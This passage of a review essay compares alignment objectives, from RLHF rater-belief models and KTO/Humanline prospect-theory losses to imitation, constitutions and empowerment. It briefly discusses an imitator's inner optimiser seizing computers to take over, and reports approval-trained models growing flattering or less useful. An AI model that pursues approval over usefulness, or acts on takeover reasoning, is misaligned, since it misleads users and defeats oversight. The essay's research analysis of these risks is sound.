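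Evaluators also have beliefs about how capable the trained system will be. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. An evaluator who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car drives badly, following that preference could make it fall off the cliff.

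To see whether real raters think this way, they showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well, showed a second group a video of it crashing, and showed a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. Those who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, though, and the analysis used 46 people per group and only the answers given with extreme confidence. Neither group differed significantly from the third.

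Dandekar and colleagues also trained simulated agents on the preferences of simulated raters, in a small grid with a cliff. An agent that moved randomly half the time scored −7.36 on average with raters who knew this, and −8.45 with raters who expected perfect play. Excessive pessimism lowered scores more. A perfect agent scored 7.92 with raters who trusted it, and 3.47 with raters who thought half its moves would be random. But accurate beliefs did not always produce the best score. An agent that moved randomly 10% of the time scored higher with raters who expected perfect play than with raters who knew its error rate.

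They recommend showing raters a fair sample of what the current agent does before asking for comparisons. That seems sensible, and it reduces the need to model raters' beliefs, since informing someone is often easier than estimating how misinformed they are. But it would not help the reviewer who can't spot a security hole.

### Mistakes as a saving of effort

In all these models, the designer decides in advance what kind of mistake to look for. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, explain why that is a problem for engineers, who need a model of people that is accurate and generalizes to new situations. The classical theory of rational choice generalizes easily, because it predicts a choice in any situation once the person's values are known, but it is often wrong. Psychologists' lists of heuristics and biases are more accurate in the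 situations they studied, but it is hard to know which heuristic people will use in a new one.

Resource rationality assumes that people think only as far as is worth the effort. Suppose that looking one, two, three or four moves ahead in a game leads to an average reward of 6, 8, 9 or 9.3, and that the effort of looking ahead is equivalent to losing 0.8 of reward per move. After subtracting the effort, the four options are worth 5.2, 6.4, 6.6 and 6.1, so a resource-rational player looks three moves ahead. If time pressure doubles the effort per move, the values become 4.4, 4.8, 4.2 and 2.9, and the player looks only two moves ahead. An observer who sees the hurried player fall into a trap three moves away should not infer that the player wanted to lose. The model explains the mistake by the effort of thinking, without a separate bias for falling into traps when hurried.

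Ho and Griffiths describe how to make this precise by treating thought as a series of decisions. Each mental step takes time or effort and provides some information, and after each one the person can keep thinking or stop and act. In one study, people chose between three snacks while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They looked longer at the snacks they valued more, which makes sense if each look gives a rough reading of a snack's value, because the most promising snacks are worth checking again. The same reasoning can explain some biases. People who can consider only a few possible outcomes of a decision get steadier estimates by concentrating on the extreme ones, even though this makes them overestimate how much extreme events matter.

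Researchers are still working out how to write such models down. Standard models of decisions under uncertainty assume that people form their beliefs rationally from everything they have observed. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) offers a more general framework that includes memory in the model, so that remembering something can be a choice that carries a penalty. So far the framework covers only one decision maker at a time, and it lets researchers express theories about people but does not test them.

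### People who plan only a few steps ahead

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a planner of this kind and compared its inferences with human judgements. Their simulated person searches a limited number of steps ahead, follows that partial plan to its end and then plans again. The limit varies at random from one plan to the next, and very short or very long searches are unlikely. The person can also slip when carrying out a plan, or briefly confuse one goal with a similar one.

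In one puzzle, a player moves through a maze to collect a red, blue or yellow gem, some of which are behind locked doors. Each key works once. The player uses a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without collecting the other keys, and gets stuck at the second door. People watching could tell as soon as the first door opened that the player wanted the red gem, even though it was now out of reach.

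The noisy-rationality model gave the opposite result. It assumes a player who considers the whole maze before every move, and such a player would hardly ever waste a key that way if they wanted the red gem. When the door opened, the model's probability fell for red and rose for yellow, the only gem the player could still reach without a key. The limited-planner model matched the human observers, because a player who thinks only a few steps ahead could easily overlook the second door.

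Across 16 such episodes, the limited planner's inferences correlated with the average human judgement at 0.87. In a second puzzle, where a player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, the correlation was 0.86. When a player who wanted "pear" first spelled "paer", people recognised the misspelling, but the noisy-rationality model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

The advantage did not hold for every kind of mistake. Noisy rationality did slightly better on simple slips in the maze, the kind of error it describes. It also did surprisingly well on short-sighted plans in the block puzzle, probably because the player had to undo only one or two moves, which random slips explained well enough. So the richer model is most useful when a mistake lasts or the player cannot undo it.

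These experiments, like those of Evans and colleagues, measure the model's agreement with onlookers. Alanqary and colleagues also wrote the mistakes themselves, choosing types that their model contains. The model limits how far ahead people plan, but they fitted that limit to the human judgements instead of calculating how much planning would be worth the effort. The study therefore supports modelling short-sighted planning more than it supports the full theory of resource rationality.

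### A principle in place of a list

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues nevertheless think that resource rationality is a better foundation than a list of biases. Any list will have gaps, and learning people's biases from data along with their preferences creates another problem. If the system may consider any bias at all, it could settle on absurd explanations, such as that people are trying to get what they least want. Assuming that mistakes come from limited time, memory and attention rules out many of these explanations while leaving room for mistakes that nobody has catalogued. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be enough to avoid a known impossibility result about separating preferences from mistakes.

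The approach can also cover very different errors. Researchers have explained the sharing of false information as a result of limited attention, and habits as a way to avoid demanding planning when time is short.

Their other reason is about how a machine should regard people. A system that looks for the simplest account of someone's behaviour might treat that person as a set of reflexes. One that assumes resource rationality looks for sensible aims behind what people do, and allows for their falling short of those aims. It also gives more weight to decisions people made after long thought. If someone clicks on one flight within seconds and chooses another after a week of comparing, the second choice should count as stronger evidence of what they want from a trip.

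This standard is attractive, but it can be too loose. If the designer can freely adjust how much effort thinking is assumed to take, almost any choice will look like a sensible way to save effort. The theory makes firm predictions only when evidence other than the choice itself, such as how long the person took or where they looked, helps to determine that amount.

Temptation is also hard for this approach to handle. The sophisticated walker knows exactly what will happen at the doughnut shop, but if there is no back road, they may still walk past the shop and give in, and thinking harder would not have helped. To build a system that served this person, the designer would need to add hyperbolic discounting by hand, much as if picking it from a list of biases. The designer would also have to decide to aim for what the person values from a distance rather than what they value at the shop door.

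## The case for building human biases into the training objective

Correcting people's mistakes means deciding which of their judgements to overrule. Some researchers would rather leave the biases in and train the system on value as people perceive it. They model perceived value using prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed from experiments with money.

### Prospect theory

Suppose a gamble pays $100 with 80% probability and loses $100 with 20% probability. It is worth $60 on average, but Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) point out in *Humanline* that most people would accept far less than $60 to give it up. Prospect theory explains why in two parts. A value function describes how good or bad each outcome feels:

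$$\text{a gain of } x \text{ feels like } x^{\alpha}, \qquad \text{a loss of } x \text{ feels like } -\lambda x^{\alpha}$$

People measure gains and losses from a reference point, often what they have now. An $\alpha$ below 1 produces diminishing sensitivity, so the second $100 feels smaller than the first. A $\lambda$ above 1 produces loss aversion. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiments, the median values were 0.88 for $\alpha$ and 2.25 for $\lambda$.

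With those parameter values, winning $100 has a subjective value of 57.5 and losing $100 has a subjective value of −129.5. At the true probabilities, the gamble has a subjective value of 0.8 × 57.5 − 0.2 × 129.5 = 20.1, the same as a sure gain of about $30.

The other part is a weighting function, which describes how people distort probabilities:

$$\Omega(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

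Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates of $\gamma$ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, the 80% chance of winning counts as only 61%, and the 20% chance of losing counts as 26%. The gamble's value falls to about 1.7, making it only as attractive as a sure gain of less than $2.

The same function treats a 1% chance of winning as about 5.5%, which helps explain why people buy lottery tickets. When there are several possible gains, people distort the chance of winning at least a given amount. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh give the example of a 60% chance of $50 and a 20% chance of $100. If the 20% chance feels like 30%, and the 80% chance of winning at least $50 still feels like 80%, then the extreme outcome gains weight at the expense of the moderate one, whose weight falls from 60% to 50%.

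*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) describes treating these biases as errors, by giving language models a summary of prospect theory and telling them to avoid the mistakes it identifies. A human-aware loss instead builds the biases into the training objective.

### KTO: from dollars to text

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, apply the value function to language models. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. It needs only a label saying whether each output is desirable, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and no comparisons between outputs. In place of money, the outcome is the log ratio that direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses as a reward:

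$$r = \log \frac{\text{new probability of the output}}{\text{starting probability of the output}}$$

If training doubles an answer's probability, $r$ is 0.69, and if training halves it, $r$ is −0.69. This is a strange substitute for dollars, because $r$ measures how much the model has changed, and only the label indicates how good the answer is.

The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $r$ over every output the current model might produce. Calculating that exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt in a batch with another prompt's answer, average $r$ over these mismatched pairs, and replace the average with zero if it is negative.

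The original value function caused numerical problems in training, so they replaced it with the S-shaped logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The loss for each output is then

$$\begin{aligned} \text{desirable:} \quad & \lambda_D\,[1 - \sigma(s(r - z_0))] \\ \text{undesirable:} \quad & \lambda_U\,[1 - \sigma(s(z_0 - r))] \end{aligned}$$

where $s$ controls how quickly the value levels off, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of output counts. Suppose $s$ and both weights are 1. Before training, a desirable answer has a loss of 0.5. If training doubles its probability while $z_0$ rises to only 0.2, the loss falls to 0.38. But if the change is so blunt that $z_0$ also rises to 0.69, the loss goes back to 0.5. The model therefore has to learn what makes this particular answer desirable.

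Ethayarajh and colleagues call a loss human-aware if it compares $r$ with a reference point and passes the difference through a function that never decreases. They prove that DPO and the clipped loss in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, both meet this definition. But the definition requires neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity, so it can include a loss that has little in common with prospect theory.

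### How well KTO works

The KTO experiments used Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged whether each model's answers beat reference answers from the data. When models were first trained to imitate good answers, as is usual, KTO kept up with DPO at every size. Without that stage, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, with significant differences at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. Human judges preferred a KTO-trained model's answer to the reference answer 72.9% of the time, against 62.1% for a DPO-trained model.

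This is impressive because KTO learned from the same preference pairs after the researchers had split them up, discarding the information about which answer had beaten which. On one model, replacing DPO with KTO raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 40.0% to 53.5%. But the same change lowered the model's score on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, from 36.5 to 31.2.

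One explanation from Ethayarajh and colleagues relies little on psychology. KTO learns most from outputs near the reference point. With $s$ at 1, an output five units away has about one thirty-eighth of the maximum influence. DPO gives the most weight to the comparisons that the model gets most wrong, some of which are mislabelled. Ignoring such comparisons helps when feedback is noisy. When feedback is clean and consistent, however, KTO may ignore hard examples that matter, so Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better. They conclude that no human-aware loss is best in every setting.

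The settings that worked best also look unlike human loss aversion. KTO gives desirable and undesirable outputs equal weight by default. When one kind is more common, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable outputs between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. The median person in the money experiments weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. In the closest test, which gave undesirable outputs double weight, the score fell from 53.5% to 47.0% on GSM8K and from 52.6% to 30.5% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that more weight on losses might suit tasks such as avoiding toxic text.

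The levelling-off of the S-shaped curve seems to matter. Replacing the curve with a straight line made the BIG-Bench Hard score fall sharply, to 6.1%. Removing the reference point lowered the score on each test by only about four points.

In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) apply the idea to control tasks such as robotics, treating safe behaviour as a gain and unsafe behaviour as a loss. They set the two weights using the numbers of safe and unsafe examples and a factor that the designer tunes, rather than measurements of people.

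### The same loss without the psychology

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) derive a similar method in a different way in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. They train an ordinary classifier to tell thumbs-up outputs from thumbs-down ones, with $r$ as its score. They prove that the classifier's loss is always greater than the DPO loss on the same data, so reducing it also limits the DPO loss. For a good answer with an $r$ of 1 and a bad one with an $r$ of −1, the classifier's loss is 0.63 and the DPO loss is 0.13.

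The plain classifier did worse than DPO but roughly caught up once Jung and colleagues subtracted from every score the midpoint between the average good score and the average bad one. That midpoint works much like KTO's reference point, but they derived it by minimizing the gap between the classifier's loss and DPO's. In the same tests, KTO gained only about half as much as DPO on Anthropic-HH, one of the datasets Ethayarajh and colleagues used.

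*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that for a simple yes-or-no classifier, KTO becomes a variant of logistic regression. KTO's success is therefore decent evidence that a loss with a reference point and a curve that levels off works well, but weak evidence that it works because people perceive text this way.

### Humanline: distorted probabilities

KTO left out the weighting function, on the grounds that people never see the full range of what a model might say. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh bring it back to explain why online training usually beats offline training. In online training, the model keeps producing new outputs and learns from the scores a reward model or a program gives them, while offline training uses a fixed dataset. Liu and colleagues argue that people judge a model by what they think it can produce, and that the model's own fresh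 outputs are closer to this than outputs from another source.

They also argue that the best online methods already distort probabilities as people do. PPO and a simpler relative, GRPO, take the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) under the current model and divide it by its probability under the previous version. If a token did better than expected, training raises its probability, but clipping removes the incentive for further increases once this ratio passes a limit such as 1.2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard explanation that clipping makes updates conservative.

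The argument that links clipping to perception has three steps:

1. For a long output with probability $p$, the perceived probability is roughly $p^{\gamma}$, so the distortion can apply one token at a time.
2. A system can imitate perceived probabilities by comparing each token's ratio with a random threshold and rejecting some tokens. The value of $\gamma$ determines how the threshold varies.
3. If the randomness shrinks to nothing, the threshold becomes fixed, and a token affects training only when its ratio lies between two limits, as with clipping.

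The third step weakens the link to people. In the first two, $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, the range that describes human distortion. To remove the randomness, the proof adds a second adjustable parameter to the threshold and lets both parameters grow without limit, which takes $\gamma$ far outside that range. The theorem therefore shows that clipping and human distortion belong to the same mathematical family, but not that clipping distorts probabilities by the same amount or in the same pattern as people do.

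Humanline makes two changes to an existing method. Every few steps, it replaces the reference model, the one in the denominator of the ratio, with the trained model from one step earlier. It also clips every token's ratio to a fixed range, typically 0.22 to 4.48, before computing the loss.

The main test used a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the model's win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length.

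| Method | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| DPO | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% |

After adjusting for length, online win rates were 1.3 to 1.6 times the offline ones, and Humanline closed the gap. Without the adjustment, though, KTO with Humanline won only 14.7% of the time, compared with 19.5% for online KTO.

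Offline GRPO with Humanline ran more than six times faster than online GRPO. In mathematics, the team had a small model produce new solutions once every 64 steps instead of at every step. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse under this schedule, but with Humanline the model solved 59.3% of the test problems, the same as with fully online training. The team had to update the reference model only every 12 to 24 steps, because updating it at every step made training collapse.

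This works only with offline outputs to which the starting model already assigns a fairly high probability. Training on the least likely quarter of outputs, where the typical token had a probability between 36% and 70%, gave significantly worse results. The source of the data also mattered for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Humanline reached a length-adjusted win rate of 67.5% with data from a smaller Gemma model and 56.3% with data from Llama 3, compared with 66.5% for online training.

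### Does human perception explain the results?

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh assume that people distort probabilities for text in the same way as for money. They call this assumption a limitation and say that measuring how people perceive so many possible outputs is intractable. Ethayarajh and colleagues had already written that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from the way people judge text.

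The theory is not settled even for choices about money. *OptScientist* (2026) uses a different rule to summarise people's repeated choices between gambles, combining the immediate reward, the mental effort of switching and what the other option would have paid. Psychologists also dispute how robust loss aversion is, and *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) cites several of the sceptical papers.

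Mathematics is the hardest case for the psychological explanation, because a program checks the answer and no person's perception enters the reward. The Humanline paper replies that the reasoning is still written in language, which is a human abstraction. That point seems too general to explain why a particular clipping range should help.

A simpler explanation fits the results at least as well. When the data are 64 steps old, the model has changed since it produced them, so limiting the size of each update should help regardless of what people perceive. The team's own tests also support this explanation. Most of the benefit came from updating the reference model, although clipping was needed to close the remaining gap. The team chose the clipping range that worked best rather than calculating it from a measured $\gamma$.

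Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, treat clipping as a rough way to keep each update small, and replace it with a smooth penalty. Suppose a token did better than expected by one unit, and the ratio of its new probability to its old one is clipped at 1.2. If the ratio reaches 1.4, the clipped objective is still 1.2, so nothing pulls the ratio back. With the smooth penalty, the objective peaks at 1.1 when the ratio is 1.2 and falls to 1.0 at 1.4, which pushes the ratio back towards 1.2. The smooth version matched GRPO on mathematics and stayed stable for longer. If clipping worked because it copied a human distortion, removing it should have done some harm. A defender of that explanation could reply that the smooth penalty also discourages extreme ratios, but then the particular shape of human perception matters less.

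Uneven clipping also has an engineering explanation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method with an upper clipping limit of 1.28 and a lower limit of 0.8. The higher upper limit gives good tokens more room to become likely, and the usual lower limit keeps the method from suppressing bad tokens too much.

Online training might outperform offline training for other reasons too. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared GRPO with offline DPO on a task that required output in a strict format. GRPO got the format right every time, even with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, whereas DPO broke down when the penalty was low. DPO trains only on the two answers in each pair and doesn't directly control the probabilities of other outputs, while an online model loses reward whenever it makes a formatting error.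 Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh reasonably describe explanations of this kind as complementary to theirs. But their experiments don't separate the psychological explanation from the others, so the results support their training method much more than the theory behind it.

### Independent comparisons

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared training methods in about 240 runs that shared the same code and training data. At 1.5 billion parameters, no alternative to DPO, including KTO, significantly outperformed it on GSM8K. In the main comparison, KTO scored 51.2% to DPO's 49.1% at that size, but 80.2% to DPO's 83.9% at 7 billion. SimPO, the best method at 7 billion, uses no reference model. Overall, the choice of loss changed scores by about one point, while online training added about nine.

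Li trained on mathematics problems, where labels are fairly clean, and Ethayarajh and colleagues expect KTO to have less of an advantage there. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that modelling human perception is a major reason some losses work.

Li did not test Humanline, and there is less outside evidence on it. In Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh says that the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, combined online and Humanline training on slightly out-of-date outputs. This suggests that developers find the approach practical, but it is not a controlled comparison.

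### Serving people or pleasing them

Prospect theory describes both how people value gains and losses and how they weigh probabilities, and these raise different problems for anyone who wants to maximise perceived value. If losing $100 feels worse than winning $100 feels good, a system that serves people has some reason to count the extra pain. But someone who treats a 1% risk of a side effect as 5.5% has misjudged the risk, and would probably want to know the correct figure. Humanline builds in this distortion of probability, which is harder to defend as something people would want.

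Neither method would teach a model to exaggerate side effects. Both apply prospect theory to changes in the probability of the model's outputs, which affects how much each training example counts. The model still learns what to aim for from the labels. If people give a thumbs-up to a flattering but wrong answer, KTO treats that answer as desirable, and nothing in the loss corrects the mistake.

Çağatan and colleagues' results show that a model's answers can win more approval while becoming less useful. They trained a Llama 3 model with a standard clipped method on a reward learned from preferences. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4.1, rose from 3.5% to 18.2%, but adjusting for length reduced the improvement to about two points (5.2% to 7.3%). Its score on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, fell from 59.6% to 47.0%. With the smooth penalty, the IFEval score fell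 only to 55.6%, and the unadjusted win rate was similar. These runs used neither KTO nor Humanline, but any method that learns from approval carries the same risk.

Win rates measure perceived quality, so they cannot show whether the two methods benefit people. The mathematics scores are objective, but they come from a task where perceived value hardly matters. A better test would be to follow people who use the system and check whether its advice turned out well for them. Ethayarajh and colleagues also call for tests in real-world settings.

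Building human biases into the objective also requires deciding whose perceptions count. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model gives B 70% of the time. With a drift penalty of weight 1, the best DPO policy gives A only 39% of the time. KTO with equal weights makes A more likely relative to B at every update. This may serve the majority better, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. They add that people's preferences depend partly on the models they use, so widespread use could make those preferences more alike. A system could then increase perceived value by changing what people like, without serving them any better.

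## The case for objectives that use no model of human choice

All the methods so far learn from people's choices or ratings, so they depend on some account of how people choose. Designers can instead copy what people do, reward results that a program can check, write down principles, set standards for the system's role, or have the system increase what people are able to do. None of these requires a theory of which choices are mistakes, at least at first.

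### Copying what people do

Imitation learning trains a system to predict what a person would do in each situation, and then to do it. Given a record of situations $s$ and actions $a$, training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\sum \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

An imitation objective is highest when the system gives each action the same probability that people did. The objective does not separate what people wanted from how they fell short of it, so the designer does not have to make that distinction. Developers already use imitation in the first stage of RLHF.

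However, a system that copies people's choices also copies their errors. The walker in the earlier example valued the café's meal more than the doughnut, but bought the doughnut 94% of the time on reaching the shop door. A perfect copy would buy it just as often. Christiano has argued that a human model that is merely accurate, including about mistakes, can't take a system beyond this kind of imitation.

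Designers can remove some errors by making the copy always take the most common action. If raters pick the better answer 73% of the time, a copy that follows the majority picks it every time. But in the earlier example of length bias, only 38% of raters chose the better answer, so the same rule would pick the worse one every time. Following the majority makes sense only if people's errors are mostly random, which is an assumption of noisy rationality.

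The best argument for imitation is about safety. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes the system to imitate people well.

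Cohen and Hutter then answer six objections, including one from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The objection is that predicting people well takes thought, so an advanced imitator might contain a part that decides what to think about, with accurate prediction as its goal. That part might try to seize more computers to predict better. They reply that its decisions have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. They argue that the simplest explanation of its experience is that its decisions affect nothing else, so it would have no reason to attempt a takeover.

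This seems plausible, but it assumes that trained systems favour simple explanations in the way the argument needs. It also applies only to systems trained purely to imitate. Developers usually train language models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring answers whether or not a person would have given them.

### Rewarding results that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can decide whether the system succeeded. A proof checker verifies every step of a proof, and a set of tests shows whether code gives the right outputs. Suppose a model writes eight programs for one problem and two pass all the tests. Each success gets a reward of 1 and each failure gets 0, so the average is 0.25. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the successes count as 0.75 better than average and the failures as 0.25 worse, and training makes the successful programs more likely.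 A longer or more flattering answer gets no extra reward, and the model can discover solutions that no person has shown it.

The method works only when a program can check the output. No program can test whether a condolence letter is kind or career advice is wise, so an assistant that handles such requests needs another source of reward for them.

Even for checkable tasks, people have to judge what to check. A program with a security hole can pass every test if nobody thought to test for security holes. Proof checkers are more reliable, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original question.

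A program can also show that code works without showing that the assistant was any help in writing it. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, wanted to measure both, so they gave a correct program a score of

$$0.999^{\,0.1 \times \text{tokens read} + 0.5 \times \text{tokens written}}$$

and an incorrect one zero. If the programmer reads 500 tokens of suggestions and writes 200, a correct program scores 0.86. If they have to read 2,000, it scores 0.74. The two weights amount to a small human model, in which reading a token takes a fifth of the effort of writing one. Ellis and colleagues used the score only to compare assistants. They note that training on it directly would require data from real users or an accurate human model.

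### Writing the principles down

Companies also write down how their models should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is a method for training a model on written principles. People can read these principles and argue about them, which is an advantage over ratings. When a rater preferred the longer, more up-to-date answer about South Africa's president, the label did not include the reason. In a written principle, a company can ask for current information without rewarding length.

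A document can't train a model by itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how Constitutional AI turns judgements about principles into training data:

1. The model answers a prompt.
2. It criticises its own answer and writes a revised version.
3. Developers train it further on the revised answers.

In a later stage of the method, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better follows a principle. Those choices train a reward model, much as human choices do in RLHF. A formula for human choice can therefore remain in the training process even when a model makes the choices.

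In both stages a language model judges compliance, having learned what words such as "harmful" mean largely from human writing. Someone then has to check its judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that without a formal theory of moral reasoning, the only general test is comparison with human judgements, which are often wrong themselves.

One proposal is to start with a set of human judgements, use formal logic to work out what follows from them, and train models on the results. Suppose people agree that an assistant must not reveal a patient's diagnosis without consent, and that a list of the patient's prescriptions would reveal it. It follows that the assistant must not share the list without consent, and that conclusion can become a new training example. This would make the training data more consistent, but it can't correct mistakes in the original judgements.

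*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticises the use of plain text to specify values. It argues that such text has no agreed structure, so its effect depends on how a model interprets it, and that developers have to keep patching vague principles that fail in new situations. In one of its examples, an AI moderator follows the wording of a rule against slurs but misses the rule's purpose, and bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.

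Edelman and colleagues would rather use structured descriptions that include what a value is for and how it relates to others. An assistant asked about health might then work out that the user wants vitality and joy, not just the longest possible life. This approach is still mostly theoretical, as they admit, while companies can already publish and revise text. Their examples show how text can fail but don't measure how often it does.

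### Setting standards for a role

Whoever writes the principles must also decide what they should describe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the standards appropriate to the system's role. For a general-purpose assistant, these are the standards of a good assistant, as agreed by the people affected. They don't object to reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people can usually say how they weigh quality against price. They are concerned with assistants that work across many parts of someone's life, as that person's preferences change.

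Supporters of these objectives argue that RLHF already aims partly at a standard rather than at raters' personal preferences. Developers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally enjoy it. On this view, the ratings are evidence about the standard, and the reward model is an attempt to learn it.

Suppose someone is choosing between jobs in two cities. A system that maximises an inferred reward will recommend whichever job scores higher, however small the difference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that allows for some options being hard to compare. It would help the person make an informed choice and stay neutral about which job is better. It would also allow for changes in the person's values without manipulating the person, and could refuse a request to harm someone else.

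An assistant still needs a human model when it has a particular person to help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that it would have to learn each user's preferences, and they suggest using structured models of human decision making to do so. The model would inform the assistant's decisions, while the agreed standards would set its objective. This is a real improvement, because the assistant would no longer maximise its guess about what the user wants regardless of the consequences. But the guess would still affect what it does, so an assistant that believed the smart pantry's owner wanted large bags of Doritos could order them while following its standards.

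### Increasing what people can do

Another approach is to help people without working out what they want. Empowerment is a measure of how much someone's actions affect what happens later. In the version that recent work uses, it is the mutual information between the person's action $A$ and a later state $S$:

$$I(A; S) = \sum_{a,s} P(a, s) \log_2 \frac{P(s \mid a)}{P(s)}$$

Suppose a person can go through either of two doors into different rooms, and takes each half the time. Their choice determines where they end up, so their empowerment is 1 bit. If a box blocks one door, they end up in the same room whatever they try, so their empowerment is zero. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment will move the box even if it doesn't know which room they want.

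The original definition of empowerment, from 2005, measured the most control a person could have under any pattern of behaviour. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses the person's actual behaviour instead, because an assistant can observe it. This makes a firm preference look like a lack of control. Someone who takes the left-hand door nine times out of ten has an empowerment of only 0.47 bits, although both doors remain open.

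Their assistant learns to predict later states both with and without knowing the person's latest action. It receives more reward when knowing the action improves its prediction of the state that actually follows. They tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitated human play. The table gives the average scores.

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferred reward | Random moves |
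|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

Empowerment did best in every kitchen. But the assistant that inferred a reward did only slightly better than random moves in the first kitchen, about the same in the second and much worse in the third, so these results are weak evidence of how empowerment would compare with a good inference method.

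Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the person's average reward. The proof assumes the person is noisily rational. It also averages over all the rewards the person might have, treating them as equally likely, so it doesn't guarantee the assistant will help with the goal they actually have.

People often want to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has far fewer choices of holiday after having a child. An assistant whose only objective was to keep options open might discourage the family from having one. To know that the family welcomes this loss of options, the assistant would need to know something about what they want.

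### A coding assistant that stops early

Ellis and colleagues apply the idea to a programming assistant, which learns to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the decisions to the programmer. For each training example, a language model estimates the probability of the code that comes next, and the method keeps the longest stretch whose joint probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the next four tokens have probabilities of 95%, 95%, 95% and 40%. The first three have a joint probability of 86%, and adding the fourth lowers it to 34%, so the assistant learns to suggest only the first three.

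In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would enjoy using this assistant more than an untrained one limited to 20 tokens per suggestion (p = 0.015). They accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. But the trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long, so the programmers may have just liked being interrupted less. The study also used a much looser threshold, about 6%, based on a pilot study.

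The gains were larger with a simulated programmer, whose success rate on difficult problems was on average 192% higher than with assistants trained to imitate stretches of code. However, the language model that simulated the programmer had also written the solutions in the training data, which may have made its next steps unusually easy to predict. The method still beat the baselines when a different model simulated the programmer.

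This method needs no reward function, but it must predict what the programmer will type. That prediction doesn't separate good code from bad. A mistake that many programmers make is predictable, so the assistant may learn to complete it for them.

### Whose options to increase

Increasing one person's options can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that the rest of the team can't find one. In the paper's experiments, set in small simulated grids, an assistant moved boxes to increase one person's empowerment while a bystander pursued separate goals. The bystander had less empowerment than under a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions.

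Those percentages are not forecasts for real offices, because Yang and colleagues designed the grids to expose the problem, and their bystanders did not adapt to the assistant. The more useful finding is that the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even on the same layout. More capable assistants did not always do more harm.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design an objective that counts everyone. They measure a person's power by how well they could attain each of many possible goals:

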